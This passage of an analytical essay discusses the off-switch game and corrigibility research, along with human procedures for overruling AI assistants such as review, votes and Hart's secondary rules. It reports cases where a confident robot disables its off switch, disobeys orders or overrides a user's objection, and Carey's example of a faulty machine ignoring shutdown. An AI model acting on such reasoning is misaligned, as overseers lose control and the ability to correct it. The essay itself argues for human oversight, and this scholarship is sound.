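Waiting for a perfect judge is always best, but its advantage shrinks from 0.40 to 0.01 as the robot grows more confident. Waiting for the fallible person helps only in the first row. At 95% confidence, the robot does better by disabling the switch and acting. A completely certain robot has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake.

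Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it gets better, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and she is discerning. The second term is large when the robot expects its best guess to be very good and she often overrules it.

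Sometimes the machine should keep control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

In the same paper, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty, which designers might add to keep a machine obedient, made the robot more willing to wait but less able to do anything valuable. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

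The model also makes the off switch the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself. A calendar assistant that can read its user's email has many other sources. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes typically unrealistic. It worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and found that this choice depends on five statistics.

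### An objection that fails to persuade

A robot that waits in the off-switch game has handed over the decision. An assistant could instead hear the objection and then decide for itself. Suppose it is 95% sure that accepting an invitation would be good for its user, and she objects. If she is as fallible as the person in the table, the probability that accepting is good falls to

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.70

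If a good acceptance gains 1 and a bad one loses 1, the expected reward is still 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so the assistant accepts the invitation despite her objection. If a bad acceptance loses 3, the expected reward is 0.70 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.20, so it stops. The assistant responds differently to the same objection because its estimate of how bad a mistake would be for her has changed, and she may never have seen that estimate.

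Now suppose she has a right of review under which an objection suspends the action until somebody rules on the objection. The assistant has to stop in both cases. This looks wasteful, because most of her objections are mistaken. Out of 1,000 proposed acceptances, she would object to 95 of the 950 good ones and 40 of the 50 bad ones. The table shows the total reward from those 135 contested acceptances.

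| What happens after an objection | If a bad acceptance loses 1 | If a bad acceptance loses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant always goes ahead | +55 | −25 |
| The assistant always cancels | 0 | 0 |
| A reviewer decides, and is right 90% of the time | +81.5 | +73.5 |

The reviewer does best in both columns, before counting the cost of the reviews. In the first column, a review is worth holding if it costs less than about 0.2. But a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time would do slightly worse in that column than an assistant that always went ahead.

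A reviewer can do better than the assistant partly by asking the user what she meant. She might have objected because of the hour or who else was coming. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when the same action is best for either of two goals, a machine can't become certain which goal a person has by seeing her take it, even if she is almost perfectly rational.

A procedure has to specify whether a contested decision stays in force during the review. Under many rights of review, it does. The Czech photographer's picture stayed off Facebook while the dispute went on, so the delay favoured the platform.

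### When the machine's model is wrong

So far, the machine has had an accurate model of how often the person makes mistakes and what she might want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) first studied a robot that has such a model and can disobey orders. On average, this robot never does worse than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person is not perfectly rational. As it learns more about her preferences, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for her.

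In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

One of their proofs shows how a missing feature leads to disobedience. A robot of this kind never follows an order if no setting of its weights would make that order the best choice. Suppose a traveller orders the robot to take a road because it passes her mother's house, but the robot considers only speed and cost. A second road is faster and cheaper than hers, and a third is slower and more expensive by the same amounts. Whatever weights the robot gives to speed and cost, one of these two roads scores at least as well as hers, so it will treat her order as a mistake however often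 she repeats it.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this. The robot starts by obeying a number of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how often it would have done the same by following its own model. If the actions often differ, the robot continues to obey. The test helped when features were missing from the model and otherwise did no harm. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

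Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that such a test catches only some errors. (CIRL is the technical name for the assistance game.) Suppose a robot's software records a good action and a bad one under the same name, so the robot cannot tell them apart. It predicts every order correctly during the test, but afterwards it performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

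Carey's main example is a programming error. An action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the machine calculate the −50 as +54. The faulty machine then rates the action above the alternative whatever it learns about the person's preferences, so it ignores an order to stop. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than anyone can gain in this game.

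If the designers instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can expect a reward of 0.9 by ordering the safe alternative and shutting the machine down if it disobeys. But this protection fails if the faulty machine can avoid reaching the point where she can stop it. Carey concludes that theorems about uncertain machines are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and wants a small, separately checked piece of software that can override the rest.

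These are constructed examples and simulations, so they do not show how often real systems would ignore people. They do reveal a weakness in relying on evidence alone. People most need to stop a machine when its model is wrong, but the machine uses that same model to judge how seriously to take their objection.

### Whether votes and complaints are just more behaviour

A defender of learning from behaviour can argue that AI systems don't have to choose between behaviour and procedures. Voting, complaining and giving orders are also behaviour, so one model could learn from them together with clicks and purchases.

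In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) model each human input as a choice. They interpret it by considering what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the machine's actions. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so she would presumably rather it stopped there than carried on as planned. If she says, "Do not go into the water", the robot could comply by standing still, but she would probably have said "Stop" if she had wanted that. Even an untrodden carpet is evidence that people in the house prefer to walk around it.

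The exponential choice rule gives the probability of each input under a possible reward function, r. If the inputs are independent once r is known, the machine can multiply these probabilities:

P(all inputs | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Each type of input has its own β, so the machine can treat some types as more reliable than others. It can also learn from a person's choice of input type. If she turned a robot off when she could have corrected it, she probably thought a correction would not be enough.

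Jeon and colleagues do not apply this to ballots or complaint forms, but it extends to them easily. An employee who voted for a rule could have voted against it or abstained. Someone who filed a complaint could have kept quiet. Since a complaint takes more effort than pressing thumbs-down, the model could count it more heavily. The model could also use evidence that a procedure would ignore, such as the twenty evening meetings a user accepted before she complained.

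If the assistant treats her complaint only as evidence, those twenty acceptances can outweigh it. In the earlier calculation, each acceptance multiplied the odds that she likes evening meetings by e², so together they multiplied the odds by e⁴⁰. Suppose the designers treat a complaint as five times as reliable as an acceptance by giving it five times the β. Her complaint then divides the odds by e¹⁰. The odds are still e³⁰ times their starting value, so the assistant books her another evening meeting.

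The designers could keep raising β for complaints. As Jeon and colleagues note, when β grows without limit, a choice becomes a constraint that rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. Her complaint would then always prevail. But people do complain by mistake, so the designers would be recording their own decision that a complaint should settle the matter as if it were a fact about her reliability.

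A model like this estimates what an input indicates about people's preferences, but not what the input decides. Suppose a company's staff vote by 501 to 499 to keep evenings free. The result is very weak evidence of which rule would suit the staff better, so a machine that had already made a confident prediction would hardly change that prediction. But the vote decides the rule just as fully as a vote of 900 to 100 would.

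Instructions also differ from evidence in who can give them and whether that person can withdraw them. The user's husband may be better than she is at predicting which meetings she will regret, but that does not entitle him to cancel them. If she withdraws her complaint, the instruction no longer applies, but the complaint is still evidence about her, and the model may reasonably keep using it.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that ethically combining several people's preferences is an open problem. They also warn that a machine with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

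### Rules about rules

Legal philosophers have long asked what makes some statements binding and others merely informative. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which tell people what to do, from secondary rules, which are about the primary ones. He imagined a society with only primary rules and described three problems it would face. A different kind of secondary rule solves each problem, and each kind has a rough counterpart among procedures for AI systems.

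| Secondary rule | Problem it solves | Closest procedure | Example for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition: what counts as a valid rule | People cannot be sure what the rules are | Input channel | The assistant follows every standard that most staff approve in a published survey |
| Change: how to make and repeal rules | Rules change only as slowly as customs do | Right of revision | A user proposes that it ask before offering any hour after six, and the staff committee rules on her proposal |
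| Adjudication: who decides whether someone broke a rule | Disputes drag on without a final answer | Right of review | A reviewer decides whether Thursday's booking broke the rule |

The first match is the loosest, because an input channel does not by itself determine which suggestions become rules. In Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, the company's staff decided which ones did, and in practice that was the rule of recognition.

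Recent work on law and AI alignment has drawn more on Hart's account of how people apply rules. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) discusses Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but whether it excludes bicycles or an ambulance is unclear. Hart held that words have a settled core of meaning and uncertain edges, where judges must use discretion. Their decisions then become precedents that guide later cases.

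Caputo suggests a similar method for public input. When someone supports a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate examples of how the principle might apply, and the person would mark the ones that fit what they meant. People who chose different principles might agree about particular cases. Caputo leaves some secondary rules open, including how much weight earlier decisions should have.

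That omission matters because precedent can allow the review of one person's case to change the rules for others. If Lance Brown Eyes's successful appeal had bound Facebook's later decisions about similar names, many other Native Americans would not have needed to appeal. Likewise, if a calendar reviewer ruled that a 5.45 meeting counts as an evening meeting when it is likely to run past six, that ruling could settle the question for all staff. But precedent also lets one reviewer change a rule for people who took no part in the case, so they would need some way to challenge the ruling.

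In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) use secondary rules to explain how law adapts, as when a legislature changes the rules of evidence or clarifies which institutions may make rules. They propose that AI systems follow laws made through legitimate institutions, so that the systems' aims change when the law does. They also want systems to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, as many human officials must.

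This would give AI systems rules that companies did not write for themselves. But law leaves most everyday choices open, including whether an assistant may offer somebody's evenings, and Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound. Detailed rules cannot fill every gap in advance either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes Hart, who thought regulating the future was hard because of our "relative ignorance of fact" and our "relative indeterminacy of aim". The staff, for example, might not know what they think about meetings at 5.45 until somebody books one.

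### Predicting an agreement instead of reaching one

Procedures take time, and an assistant with a minute to resolve a clash between two meetings can't hold a vote. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement that rational parties would reach. Contractualism is the view that rules are justified if the people they affect would agree to them under suitable conditions. Because reaching such agreements takes a lot of time and effort, the system would use shortcuts that give up some accuracy to save effort.

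This is sensible for a clash between two meetings. The staff would probably agree that a meeting with a client in another time zone should take priority over a weekly catch-up, and asking them each time would annoy them. It is harder to say whether a company could replace its procedures entirely with predictions of their results.

Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 95% of staff votes, and the company uses it to decide 200 questions a year without holding any votes. It would get about ten results wrong, and nobody would know which. The company also couldn't tell if accuracy later fell to 80%, because it would have no new votes to check against. It could hold votes on a random tenth of the questions, but the staff would still need a way to overturn wrong predictions on the rest.

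Taking part in a procedure can also change what people want, as it did for the Pittsburgh volunteer who stopped considering a charity's size. A model trained on that volunteer's earlier choices would not have predicted this. A better model might, but it would have to distinguish changes made for good reasons from those caused by fatigue or pressure. The proposal's use of "rational" raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this cannot be determined from behaviour alone.

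A more basic objection is that a value is a human value only if some people hold it, so people must at some point confirm that a system has understood them correctly. Their first reactions need not be final, since they could deliberate, hear from experts or use an AI system to find contradictions in what they have said. But if nobody has endorsed an agreement, the system has only predicted one, even if the prediction is good.

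A system could still point out that two rules conflict, draft a revision and predict who would object, while the people concerned decide whether to adopt it. For minor questions, the predicted outcome could take effect unless, say, twenty employees asked for a real vote. This would save most of the time that voting takes and still let staff overrule the system. The system would need to tell them what it had decided on their behalf, because they couldn't overrule a decision they didn't know about.

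### When binding input does harm

Making every objection binding would give each person a veto. Suppose an assistant serves 100 employees, and each of them independently objects by mistake to 1% of its actions. The probability that at least one of them objects to a given action is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the assistant would be suspended most of the time. Limiting the veto to the people an action directly affects would reduce the problem, but one of them could still object repeatedly just to block a colleague.

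A delay can also do more harm than the action. If a building's safety system detects smoke and calls the fire brigade, a binding objection from someone who thinks it's burnt toast could lead to deaths. A car that stops on command in the middle lane of a motorway endangers its passengers. The procedure could let the machine finish an urgent action or reach a safe stopping point first, and have someone review its actions afterwards. These exceptions need to be narrow, and someone other than the machine should write them, because a faulty machine could classify everything as urgent.

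A vote can bind people to a result that harms them. If 60% of the staff vote to give all the late meetings to the other 40%, the vote settles the question, but unfairly. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but it would also let one person keep an unfair rule in place. Constitutions usually protect some rights from an ordinary majority, so somebody has to choose those rights before the voting starts.

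A person may also be unable to judge the consequences of an instruction, like the toddler in the car. A parent or guardian could then hold the right to stop the car instead. For adults, the machine's estimate of their competence is a poor reason to take that right away, because a machine with a wrong model may mistake sensible objections for confusion. An assistant could instead explain why it thinks the user is mistaken and ask her to confirm. If she still wants the seven o'clock meeting cancelled, the assistant should cancel it, even if she will probably regret it on Friday.
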